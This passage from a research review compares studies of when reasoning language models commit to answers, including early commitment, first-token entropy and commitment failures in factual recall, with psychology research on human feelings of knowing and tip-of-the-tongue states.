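Datta and colleagues counted the traces in which the forced answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end. They tested four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of effort. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the answer never changed in 50–68% of traces, or 59–73% after removing short flips. It never changed in only 8–31% of traces on mathematics problems, but in 87–99% when the task was to choose one software tool from a list.

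The number of possible answers affects these shares. A model with four options has few answers to switch to, and it can lean slightly toward B throughout. A model that has to produce a year has far more alternatives, so the multiple-choice figure of about half may not apply to open questions.

After the first proposed answer, a reasoning trace seldom contains a different one. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that 84–89% of traces on mathematics and multiple-choice questions contained only one distinct proposed answer, although it was proposed five to nine times in the average trace.

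Probes can predict some answers before the trace begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes applied to five small models before any reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 in nearly every test on three tasks, such as spotting anachronisms. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that when a model settles on an answer depends more on which model it is than on how difficult the task is. This partly conflicts with the evidence so far, which suggests that models commit early when they don't need to reason and later when they do. The researchers forced models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and GPQA-Diamond questions. A single sentence usually moved the model from no clear answer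 to its final one. Google's Gemma 4 26B often reached that sentence after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

The difference may arise because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace for a question the model could answer correctly without reasoning. That filter would have removed many of the traces in which Boppana and colleagues found early commitments on MMLU. The remaining questions all need some reasoning, and for those, a model's general tendencies plausibly matter more than the task.

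Scalena and colleagues also found that the text after commitment has little effect on the answer. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics, they altered a fifth of the numbers after the decisive sentence, and the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they instead altered a fifth of the numbers up to and including that sentence and removed everything after it, the answer stayed the same in 61%. They then trained a probe to detect commitment as the model generated the trace, rather than afterwards. On mathematics problems, the probe signaled commitment too early in 2–16% of traces, depending on the model.

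#### A measure that misses wrong answers

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked at each reasoning step whether the model had committed to the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. They tested nine models on seven reasoning benchmarks, and counted a model as committed if its activations, translated directly into word probabilities, gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. The two measures matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the text continued while the answer's probability hardly moved, and the committed answer never changed during those steps.

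This is useful evidence about correct answers but little evidence about failed recall. The measure tracks only the correct year, so a model that had firmly settled on a wrong one would count as uncommitted. If the text also never mentioned the correct year, every step would count as a match, and the trace would appear to record the model's state perfectly. The test for whether the text has reached the answer is also loose, because a mention of the correct answer counts even when it is only one of several options.

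### An open-ended factual test

Most of this work uses multiple-choice questions or mathematics, where a model can eliminate options or calculate. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) includes Natural Questions, where the model has to produce a fact in its own words. Liu and Wang forced an answer after every sentence and computed the share of the trace that the model needed before its answer stopped changing. In the moss example, this would be 3 of 6 sentences, or 0.5.

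The main analysis used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the fraction of the trace that came before the model committed to an answer was most often close to 0. It was most often around 0.8 on two sets of mathematics problems, and near 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond and a harder mathematics competition. The model got only 35% of the Natural Questions right, so many of its early commitments there were probably to wrong answers.

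Liu and Wang then stopped the trace once several forced answers in a row agreed. On Natural Questions, this raised accuracy in all five models they tested, by 0.8 to 4 percentage points. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 35.0% to 38.4% with 37% fewer tokens. The same rule hurt accuracy badly on mathematics, cutting that model's score on one set from 91% to 55%. When Liu and Wang read the factual traces, they found that the models sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones.

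A short stretch of reasoning seems to help recall, but much of the text after it adds nothing or does slight harm. The model that gained from early stopping still wrote about 330 tokens per question, and Ma and Hewitt's models lost accuracy when they had to answer with an empty trace.

### The first token of the answer

When a model answers without a trace, its choice of first token does much of the work of commitment. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reports tests of 16 models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, that answered factual questions directly. At each token the researchers computed the entropy

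H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answering TriviaQA, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer and then fell sharply, as expected, since the start of a name narrows down the rest. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token. Across the 16 models and three sets of questions, first-token entropy predicted errors with an AUROC between about 0.6 and 0.85.

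The entropy of the first answer token is a useful signal on open-ended factual questions, and it is available before the model has written any of its answer. But it may partly reflect the difficulty of the question, since a question about an obscure person may spread out the first-token probabilities in any model. The figures also come from direct answers, without a reasoning trace. In a reasoning model, the first token of the final answer comes after the whole trace, so its entropy can't be used to detect a failed recall during the trace unless someone forces the model to answer earlier.

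The next experiment gave the model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. On questions whose answer has at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40–50%, and it did not shrink as models got larger. Supplying a random token instead lowered accuracy. In checks on Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening phrase made no difference. Supplying the correct token fixed about two-thirds of the errors where the model had ranked that token second to fifth, and under a third of those where it had ranked it below the top thousand.

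#### Recognizing a correct start

The cue gives away part of the answer. If a question asks which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and the answer starts with "P", a model could guess Paris without having stored the fact. The researchers therefore ran a "crossed-cue control". They took questions where the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates, and paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two that ask for a city. They matched the pairs so that the model gave the correct and incorrect first tokens similar probabilities.

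The model then continued each question twice, once from the first token of that question's answer and once from the first token of its partner's. If the answers are Paris and London, the model continues each question from "P" and from "L". Each token is the correct start for one question and an incorrect start for the other, so a token that is easy to continue can't by itself produce an overall difference between correct and incorrect starts.

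Either start usually made the model change its answer. The 8-billion-parameter Llama changed 74% of its answers after the correct start and 78% after the incorrect one, so a change of answer shows only that the model was unsure. But the four models in this test continued the correct start with lower entropy than the incorrect one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This modest effect shows that they had some information about the right answer beyond its type and initial probability.

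This information is hard to use without knowing the answer. The control compares the correct start with an incorrect one that was about equally likely, but in ordinary use the correct start has to beat the model's top choice. The researchers tried 36 possible first characters on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and selected the continuation in which the model was most confident. At least one continuation was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but the search helped little. The model continued the correct start more confidently than most of the alternatives but usually less confidently than its own wrong start. A system that checks for a failed recall by comparing the model's confidence in different answers would have the same problem.

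### Commitment failure

A model can also choose the wrong first token while giving the right answer more probability overall. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", each of which can begin an accepted name for the cathedral. Together, the cathedral's names had a probability of about 0.50, but the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.312. The model answered wrongly because it always wrote the most probable token.

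To find such cases, they add up the probability of every token that can begin an accepted wording of the answer:

P_mass(c) = Σ P(v | question), summed over all v in S_c

Here c is the answer and S_c is the set of first tokens of its wordings. If the correct answer has a total of at least 0.2 and the model still gets the question wrong, the paper calls this a commitment failure. "Commitment" here means choosing the first answer token, which may not coincide with latent commitment in a trace.

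Nine instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, answered 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest Qwen model and 41% in the largest. In the Llama models, they rose from 16% (401 of 2,559 errors) with 1 billion parameters to 47% (780 of 1,659) with 70 billion. Larger models made fewer errors, but a greater number of them were commitment failures, in which the right answer had seemed available to the model.

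These percentages overstate how often the model had the right answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token was correct and the answer went wrong later. For example, the model writes Adam Levine when the answer is Adam Smith. Some of the probability on "Adam" belonged to Adam Levine, but the sum counts all of it toward Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues also graded answers by matching them against a list of accepted wordings, so a correct answer in an unlisted wording could count as a commitment failure.

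In the stricter cases, the first token itself was wrong. These cases rose from 2.9% to 6.0% of errors in the Qwen models and from 3.3% to 10.2% in the Llama models, so the trend with size still holds, but the percentages are much lower.

The cathedral example is typical of small models and of models without instruction tuning, where several wordings of the right answer split its probability. In large instruction-tuned models, nearly all the probability of the right answer is on one wording, and a wrong token has a higher probability than that wording. In the strict cases, the average probability of that wrong token rose from 0.31 to 0.57 across the Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 across the Llama models. Without instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.30 at every size, so scale alone does not explain the rise.

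This makes first-token entropy less reliable as a warning, since entropy tends to fall as a wrong token becomes more dominant. P_mass can't replace it because computing P_mass requires the correct answer, but it can be used to analyze errors afterward.

Yeom and colleagues also had a 9-billion-parameter model answer 500 questions in full sentences, so that other words came before the answer. Two or more tokens before the answer began, P_mass did not predict correctness. The model was choosing words like "the" or "was" at those points, so its next-token probabilities had almost nothing to do with the answer. Most tokens in a reasoning trace are like this. A researcher who wants to read the model's preference among answers from its output probabilities mid-trace therefore has to force it to start answering.

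### How much of a trace comes before commitment

If a model always settled on an answer before writing anything, reasoning could not improve its accuracy. The gains from reasoning that Gekhman and colleagues measured therefore set a rough lower limit on how often Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its answer. The true share is probably higher, because changes from right to wrong cancel some of the gain and changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy.

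A model that gives the same answer every time without reasoning may still change it when it reasons. Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where Oasis played their first show. A model might give the same wrong answer in all eight attempts without reasoning, but reach the right one in two of eight attempts with reasoning.

For many single-fact questions, the part of the trace before commitment is short or empty. Liu and Wang's result suggests that this is the most common case on Natural Questions, and it is true of at least half of the traces in multiple-choice tests. For these questions, a warning before commitment has to come from the question itself, the activations as the model reads it, or an answer forced before the trace begins.

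When reasoning does change the answer, the model writes some text before settling on one, but that text may contain little useful information. As the "Let me think." experiment showed, a model can move from a wrong answer to a right one without mentioning either in the text. An early warning of failed recall is also most likely to be wrong on these questions, because an answer forced at the start would often be incorrect, and its first token might well be uncertain, even though the model would later recall the fact.

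## How people judge whether they know what they cannot recall

Someone who cannot recall the year of the moss may still be sure that they know it, or sure that they never did. A feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that they would recognize an answer they cannot now recall. Since the 1960s, psychologists have measured how often such judgments are right and tested what they are based on. Their results can be compared with the signals in a reasoning trace.

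Most experimenters ask for the judgment after a person has tried and failed to recall the answer, whereas an early warning must come before the model answers. The person then has to judge whether the fact is in memory at all, which means telling a recall failure from an encoding failure.

### Recall, judgment and recognition

Most studies follow the procedure of Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, which has three steps:

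1. The participant tries to recall the answers to a series of questions.
2. For each answer they could not recall, they judge whether they would recognize it.
3. They take a multiple-choice test on those same questions.

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give an example from Hart's test, a question about the solar system with the choices Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In their own experiments, people who ended up with no answer searched their memory longer when they had a stronger feeling of knowing. When people gave a wrong answer, this relationship disappeared or reversed.

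Like the completion test that Calderon and colleagues gave to models, the recognition test can show that someone stored a fact they could not produce. But a person guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so a correct choice doesn't prove they had stored the fact.

Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and found that the participants' judgments predicted fairly well which answers they would recognize. According to Koriat (1995), many later studies replicated this, including some that replaced the recognition test with relearning the answers or identifying them when they were briefly flashed.

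The procedure can also reveal to people that their answer was wrong. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, imagines an experimenter who asks for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. The experimenter goes on to the next question if the person says Andorra, but asks for a feeling-of-knowing judgment if the person says Liechtenstein, which reveals the error. This hint can change both the judgment and the person's later choice.

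### Words on the tip of the tongue

A person in a tip-of-the-tongue state cannot recall a word but feels that it is about to come. In *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) produced several hundred of these states by reading people definitions of rare English words and asking for the word. Before the word came to them, people knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the main stress fell. They could also name words similar in sound or meaning. The closer they were to recalling the word, the more accurate this information was.

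The first and last letters of the similar-sounding words people offered matched the missing word more often than the middle letters did. Koriat and Lieblich (1975) re-examined this result and concluded that only the first letters provide much evidence about how people store and retrieve a particular word. A word's meaning is related to its form, so people may be able to guess some of the other letters without knowing the word.

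At the end of each trial, Brown and McNeill revealed the word on their list and asked whether it was the one the person had been seeking. If it wasn't, and the person could produce the word they had in mind, Brown and McNeill compared the partial information with that word instead. This matters because Koriat and Lieblich (1974) found that the accuracy of partial information differed greatly depending on whether the person and the experimenter had the same word in mind.

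*A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) found that people have tip-of-the-tongue states about once a week in everyday life, and more often as they age. Proper names often cause them. In about half of cases, the person recalls the word before the state passes.

*Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States* (Cleary and Schwartz, 2025) describes a tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling that we can or will remember something. A feeling of knowing is a feeling that we would recognize it. Someone may be confident of picking Santiago from a list of South American capitals without any sense that the name is about to come to them. An experimenter can ask people whether they have a feeling of knowing about any question, and they may say they have none.

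Giving people the first letter of an answer helps them recall it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reports a similar effect when models are given the first token.

### Direct access and cue familiarity

In Hart's direct-access account of the feeling of knowing, memory includes a monitor that can detect whether an item is in storage even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files so that nobody has to open one to find out whether it exists. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned.

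If Hart is right, the feeling should depend on the stored answer. Making the answer easier to remember should strengthen the feeling, and making the question more familiar should not.

*Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (Schwartz and Metcalfe, 1992) tested both predictions with pairs of words. The first word of each pair was the cue, and people had to recall the second. To make some of the second words more memorable, the experimenters had people generate them instead of reading them. This improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing. To make some of the cues more familiar, they had people rate beforehand how pleasant those words were. This strengthened the feeling of knowing but did not improve recall.

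That is the opposite of what direct access predicts. It fits the cue familiarity account, in which the feeling of knowing depends on how familiar the question's terms seem, regardless of what the person knows about the answer. The evidence from general-knowledge questions was less clear, because in one of Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments, showing people the answer beforehand also strengthened the feeling.

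Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had people learn two lists of word pairs. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that people had a stronger feeling of knowing for the second list when it reused the cues from the first, but not when it reused the answers.

Even a familiar setting can strengthen the feeling of knowing. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* compared people's memory for newly learned items in a new context and in one the experimenters had made familiar beforehand. The average rating of that feeling was 36 in the new context and 45 in the familiar one, but people recognized nearly the same share of the items they had failed to recall (39% and 40%).

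### Judging before the answer could come to mind

If the feeling depends on the question, people should be able to judge whether they know an answer before they have had time to find it. Reder (1987) tested this with a speeded choice, often called the game-show design because game-show contestants may press the buzzer before they have the answer. Participants read a general-knowledge question and decided as quickly as possible whether they could answer it. They took about 1.7 seconds, including reading time.

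A fast judgment alone doesn't rule out direct access, since a monitor might also be fast, so Reder also varied how familiar the questions were. Participants first judged how common certain words were, and some of those words later appeared in the questions. People were more likely to say they could answer questions containing these words, but were not correspondingly more likely to recall or recognize the answers.

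Arithmetic is a cleaner test because the experimenter controls which answers people could have learned. Reder and Ritter, in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), showed people problems such as 25 + 39, some of them many times. For each problem, people quickly chose either to retrieve the answer from memory or to calculate it. The experimenters then mixed in new problems made from familiar parts, such as 25 + 46 or 25 × 39. The more often people had seen the parts, the more often they judged that they knew the answer, even though they had not learned it during the experiment and checking memory for it should have found nothing.

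Reder and Ritter concluded that an early feeling of knowing is not just an early retrieval of the answer. In a later experiment by Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), repeated exposure to a problem increased people's feeling that they knew the answer, even though they had too little time to find it.

The speeded choice is the human experiment closest to a warning before latent commitment, because people make the judgment before they have searched their memory. The results suggest that such an early judgment mostly reflects whether the question looks familiar.

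#### Quick "don't know" responses

People can also say very quickly that they don't know something. Most people could say at once that they don't know the moss botanist's middle name, without searching through all the middle names they have heard. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) distinguished these fast "don't know" responses from slow ones. People respond fast when the question brings nothing relevant to mind, and take longer when it does because they have to check whether what they remember is enough to answer the question.

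Making a question more familiar should therefore slow people down even if they don't know the answer. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite two studies that support this, including one by Glucksberg and McCloskey. As questions became more familiar, people took longer to say "don't know" and were more likely to claim wrongly that they knew. So a quick "don't know" is evidence that the question is unfamiliar, which usually means the person never learned the answer.

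### Accessibility

In Koriat's account, people judge whether they know an answer by accessibility, which is how much related information comes to mind when they search, and how easily, whether or not it is correct. A person trying to recall a name may think of a first letter, a face or a similar name, and the more of these details they find, the more they feel that they know the name. They can't directly tell which details are right, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

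To test this, Koriat needed material that people knew nothing about beforehand. Thirty students each memorized 40 nonsense strings of four consonants, such as FKDR. After each string, they named ink colors for 18 seconds and then reported as many letters as they could. They earned a point for each correct letter but got nothing for that string if any letter they reported was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recognize the string, and tried to pick it from eight options.

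Students' average rating rose from 18 when they reported no letters to 88 when they reported four. Koriat then compared strings for which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When there were more wrong letters, the rating was higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was lower in 15 of the 19 comparisons that showed a difference in recognition.

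These results also explain how people can be accurate without a monitor. Suppose someone says "I know it" whenever any answer comes to mind and "I don't" whenever none does. If most answers that come to mind are right, this rule works well, even though the person can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. In Koriat's experiment, 89% of the reported letters were correct. The ratings predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.55, and the number of letters reported predicted it about as well, at 0.58. Both the rule and people's feelings of knowing fail on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind.

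#### Wrong details in general knowledge

In *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016) tested general knowledge instead of memory for consonants. They asked 25 students 63 questions, such as who plays the main character in the television series *Frasier*. The students rated their feeling of knowing from 1 to 10 and then wrote down up to six related things they knew. A student who could not name the actor might write that he was balding. In Koriat's experiment, students gave the rating after writing down the letters, so they could have based it on how many they had just written. Norman and colleagues ruled this out by asking for the rating first.

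The feeling was stronger when students knew more correct details, with an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.14 for wrong details. But the effect of wrong details came entirely from the difference between having none and having one. Among questions with at least one wrong detail, more wrong details made no difference (0.01), while more correct details still strengthened the feeling (0.18).

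This counts against the strict version of Koriat's account, in which right and wrong details contribute equally to the judgment. People seem to have some sense of which details are right, perhaps because correct ones come to mind more easily. Koriat's model allows for this because it includes how easily details come to mind as well as how much does.

The table compares what the three accounts predict for the feeling of knowing.

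| Change | Direct access | Cue familiarity | Accessibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's terms become more familiar | No change | Stronger | Stronger only if more comes to mind | Stronger |
| The answer becomes easier to recall | Stronger | No change | Stronger if more comes to mind | Usually no change |
| More wrong details come to mind | No change | No change | Stronger | Stronger for letter strings; for general knowledge, only the first wrong detail matters |

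### Combining familiarity and accessibility

The cue familiarity and accessibility accounts can both be right if the processes they describe happen at different times. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that people first react to how familiar the question seems. They give up quickly unless it seems familiar enough, in which case they search their memory, and whatever comes to mind adds to their feeling of knowing the answer. This combined account predicts, as neither does alone, that the number of possible answers a person can think of should matter mainly for familiar questions and mainly after some delay.

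They tested the idea with sets of four questions. In one set, they asked who composed *Swan Lake* and who choreographed it, and asked the same two questions about a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Most people can name more composers than choreographers. Across all the sets, people could list about seven members of the large categories, such as composers, in 40 seconds and two of the small ones, such as choreographers.

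Forty students tried to answer the questions and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, where guessing gives 25%. The average estimate was 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. It was also higher for large categories (45%) than for small ones (38%), mostly when the subject was familiar. This difference would fit if people were responding to how many names come to mind. If they were reasoning about their chances, larger categories should have lowered their estimates, since having more composers to choose from, for example, should make it harder to find the right one.

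Direct access can't explain the pattern, which was the same in eight sets of questions for which no student recalled any correct answers. Students got only 28% right on the recognition test overall, so a monitor of stored answers would have had almost nothing to detect.

#### The timing experiment

The next experiment tested the timing with 60 students, who read each question and decided whether their later choice between two answers should count. If it did, they gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience. Half of the students decided at once, taking 2.2 seconds on average, and the other half had to wait 10 seconds.

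| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed at once | 60% | 22% | 48% | 35% |
| Bets placed after 10 seconds | 70% | 28% | 57% | 40% |

Familiarity had by far the larger effect, as the two-stage account predicts. But category size also affected the immediate bets, which the account does not predict. It still had an effect when another 20 students bet even faster, in 1.7 seconds (55% for large categories and 48% for small ones).

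After the delay, category size mattered more for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones. In the immediate bets, this difference was not significant. The pattern is consistent with the two-stage account, but the experiment doesn't establish that the delay caused it, because the contrast between the immediate and delayed groups was not significant.

Koriat and Levy-Sadot revised the account, suggesting that some related information comes to mind automatically as a person reads the question, before any deliberate search. They also cite a study of tip-of-the-tongue states by Schwartz and Smith (1997) that found the reverse pattern, in which the amount of accessible information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar. The effect of familiarity is well established, but the order of the two stages is much less certain.

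### How accurate people are

Hart measured the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions with a difference score, the share of answers people recognized when they had felt they would minus the share they recognized when they had not felt they would. Nelson (1984) compared eight measures in *A comparison of current measures of the accuracy of feeling-of-knowing predictions* and recommended gamma, which became common.

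*A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) gives a good estimate of how well people judge whether they know general-knowledge answers they cannot recall. In the study, 168 students answered questions such as "What is the capital of Chile?" until they had missed a set number, usually 12 or 15. Each student then ranked the missed questions by comparing them with one another and judging which answers they were more likely to recognize. Depending on the group, the final test was multiple choice with four or eight options, relearning the answers, or identifying them from brief flashes. The average gamma, a rank correlation between the students' rankings and their test performance, was 0.28.

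Norman and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. The next table converts between the two measures, giving limits where the share of ties is unknown.

| Study | Material | Gamma | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | General knowledge | 0.28 | About 0.64 |
| Norman and colleagues | General knowledge | At least 0.10 | 0.55 |
| *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* | Newly learned items | 0.00 to 0.23 | At most 0.62 |
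| Koriat | Letter strings | 0.55 | At most 0.78 |

Koriat's figure is the highest partly because it includes strings that students had recalled in full, and people can easily predict that they will recognize those. The other three figures cover only answers that people had failed to recall.

The recognition test limits how accurate people's judgments can appear. In Norman and colleagues' experiment, students picked the right one of four options for 33.7% of the answers they had not recalled. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew only about 12% of these answers and guessed the other correct ones by luck. Even a student who could tell exactly which answers they knew would have an AUROC of only about 0.67, because lucky guesses can't be predicted. An AUROC of 0.55 is still weak against that limit, but less weak than it is against a perfect score of 1.

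The same estimate implies that most of the students' misses were encoding failures. By contrast, the strongest models on WikiProfile had stored most of the facts they missed, although the two sets of questions were very different.

The accuracy of the students' feeling of knowing also depended on what else they could recall. When they could report at least one correct detail, the feeling predicted whether they would recognize the answer with an AUROC of 0.59. When they could report none, the AUROC was 0.51, which is indistinguishable from chance.

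### A person's own feeling against the difficulty of the question

A person's feeling of knowing may reflect little more than how hard the question is for everyone, a confound that also affects signals in a trace. Nelson and colleagues compared each student's ranking of the questions with two others that used no information about that student. One was based on how many other people could recall the answer, and the other on how strongly other people who had failed to recall it felt that they knew it.

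The difficulty of the question, measured by how often other people recalled the answer, predicted performance best, with an average gamma of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the student's own feeling of knowing and 0.12 for other people's feelings. Difficulty was clearly a better predictor than the student's own feeling on the two multiple-choice tests, but the two did not differ on relearning.

When students compared the same two questions again, they gave the same answer 83% of the time, and most reversals involved questions they had ranked next to each other, so inconsistent judgments don't explain the result. Their feelings were stable but partly wrong, often in the same way as other people's. A student's feeling of knowing had a gamma of 0.41 with the feelings of others who had missed the question, higher than its gamma with the student's own later performance.

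Considering a question's difficulty would help people judge whether they know an answer they cannot recall, but they may not estimate difficulty well. Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman (1984) asked students to estimate what share of people would know each answer. On questions the students could not answer themselves, their estimates rose by only 24 points for every 100-point rise in the true share.

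The feeling still reflects more than a question's difficulty. When Nelson and colleagues compared only questions of similar difficulty, the student's own feeling predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.34, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. Difficulty had a gamma of 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. This is the nearest human counterpart to comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Among questions for which a student's feeling was equally strong, difficulty still predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.28. Since each contains information that the other lacks, combining them should predict recognition better than either alone, although Nelson and colleagues did not test this.

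## When human feelings of knowing mislead

Nelson and colleagues found that people who miss the same question often share a mistaken feeling about it, so some questions seem to mislead almost everyone. Psychologists have learned to write such questions on purpose and have found several reasons they mislead people.

### Familiar questions

The arithmetic problems in the two experiments of *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* made people feel that they knew answers they had never learned. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) gives details of the second experiment. People practiced 18 problems over 200 trials, half with multiplication and half with an invented operation called "sharp". They had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. If they chose retrieval, they had to start answering within 1.4 seconds, which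 was too little time to calculate.

The experimenters then mixed in practiced problems with the operation switched, so someone who had practiced 23 × 27 might now see 23 # 27. People chose to retrieve the answer as often for switched problems as for practiced ones, although they did not know the answers to the switched problems.

They may have mistaken the switched problem for the old one and begun to recall the old answer, in which case the feeling would come from a wrong answer rather than from familiarity. Schunn and colleagues tested this with problems that people saw often but seldom answered. On five of every seven appearances, the screen went blank as soon as people had chosen whether to retrieve the answer, so they had no chance to learn it. They knew the answers to about 10% of these problems, compared with 26% of the others. But when they had spent the same total time on both kinds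 of problem, they were equally likely to choose retrieval.

The scoring encouraged people to overclaim. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation only 5, so retrieval was worth trying even with a one-in-ten chance of success. *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009) repeated the task with the same points, and only 20–45% of attempted retrievals were correct, depending on the stage of the experiment. But the scoring was the same for every problem, so it can't explain why people chose retrieval more often for the familiar ones.

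Schunn and colleagues explain the illusion with a model of memory as a network. Each number, operation and whole problem is a node with some level of activation. Seeing a problem activates its parts, and each part passes activation to the problems it has appeared in:

activation passed from s to r = Aₛ × Sₛᵣ / (sum of the strengths of all links from s)

Here Aₛ is the activation of part s, and Sₛᵣ is the strength of its link to problem r. The feeling of knowing depends on the most active problem node.

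In the experiment, each number appeared in two problems and each operation in eight. If all links are equally strong, a number passes half its activation to each of its problems, while an operation passes an eighth. The model starts each part at an activation of 50, so a practiced problem receives 25 from each number and 6.25 from the operation, or 56.25 in total. When the operation is switched, the old problem still receives 50 from the two numbers. The feeling of knowing is therefore almost as strong, although the answer is different.

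The model explained 85% of the variance in how often people chose retrieval in Reder and Ritter's second experiment. A version with shuffled predictions still explained 54%. Much of the fit therefore came from giving each person a separate threshold for choosing retrieval.

People had the same kind of illusion with Reder's general-knowledge questions when they had recently seen words from a question. Their quick judgments on the other questions were fairly accurate, according to *Why Students Think They Understand*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers.

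### Deceptive questions

People can also feel that they know an answer because wrong information comes to mind easily. *Illusions of Knowing* (Koriat, 1998) points out that people asked for the capital of Australia think of Sydney more often than Canberra.

Koriat measures a question's accessibility by the share of people who give any answer, which here is 75%. He measures the quality of what comes to mind by the share of those answers that are right, which is 15 of 75, or 20%. The 25 people who give no answer may still think of a harbor or the first letter of a name. These fragments probably belong to Sydney, but people can't tell that without knowing the answer, so they feel they know the capital.

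If 60 people had said Canberra and 15 Sydney, accessibility would still be 75%, and the feeling should be about as strong. But 80% of the answers would be right, as would most of the fragments. Koriat's account predicts that the two kinds of question will produce similar feelings but very different results on a recognition test. It also predicts that among questions like the one about Australia, stronger feelings should go with worse recognition, because when a question brings more to mind, the additional information is mostly wrong.

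In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) tested these predictions on 36 students with 95 questions. He followed Hart's procedure, except that students estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options even when they had already recalled an answer. Koriat counted a question as deceptive if more than half of the recalled answers were wrong. The question about the first Roman emperor was deceptive because 14 students gave a name and none said Augustus. Only six students answered the question about Bob Dylan's original surname, but all of them were right.

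On the 52 ordinary questions, the students' estimates predicted recognition with a gamma of 0.69. On the 37 deceptive ones, gamma was −0.05, indistinguishable from chance. When Koriat counted only questions a student had left blank, gamma was 0.50 for the ordinary questions and −0.05 for the deceptive ones. Students were also overconfident about the deceptive questions. On the ones they felt surest about, they estimated a 94% chance of success on average but picked the right answer only 31% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

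#### Quick judgments

In the first experiment, feelings of knowing stopped predicting knowledge, but stronger feelings did not go with less knowledge. Koriat suspected that some students had good reasons for their strong feelings, since someone who has lived in Canberra will remember a lot about it. He expected a reversal if students judged before they had time to consider what they remembered. In a second experiment, 30 students had five seconds to estimate their chance of picking the right answer from two options, without deliberately searching for it. Koriat added questions that bring little to mind, and analyzed only the questions for which students wrote no answer.

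| Type of question | Average estimate | Right on the test | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 76% | 44% | −0.18 |
| Little comes to mind | 59% | 45% | 0.02 |

Students gave ordinary and deceptive questions the same average estimate, although they did far better on the ordinary ones. They did about equally badly on deceptive questions and on those that brought little to mind, but felt much surer of the deceptive ones. For example, Koriat asked Israeli students which US states Yale University and the College of William and Mary are in. Most of the students who named a state for Yale were wrong, and those who couldn't name one still felt strongly that they knew it. The William and Mary question usually brought no answer to mind, and students correctly felt that they did not know.

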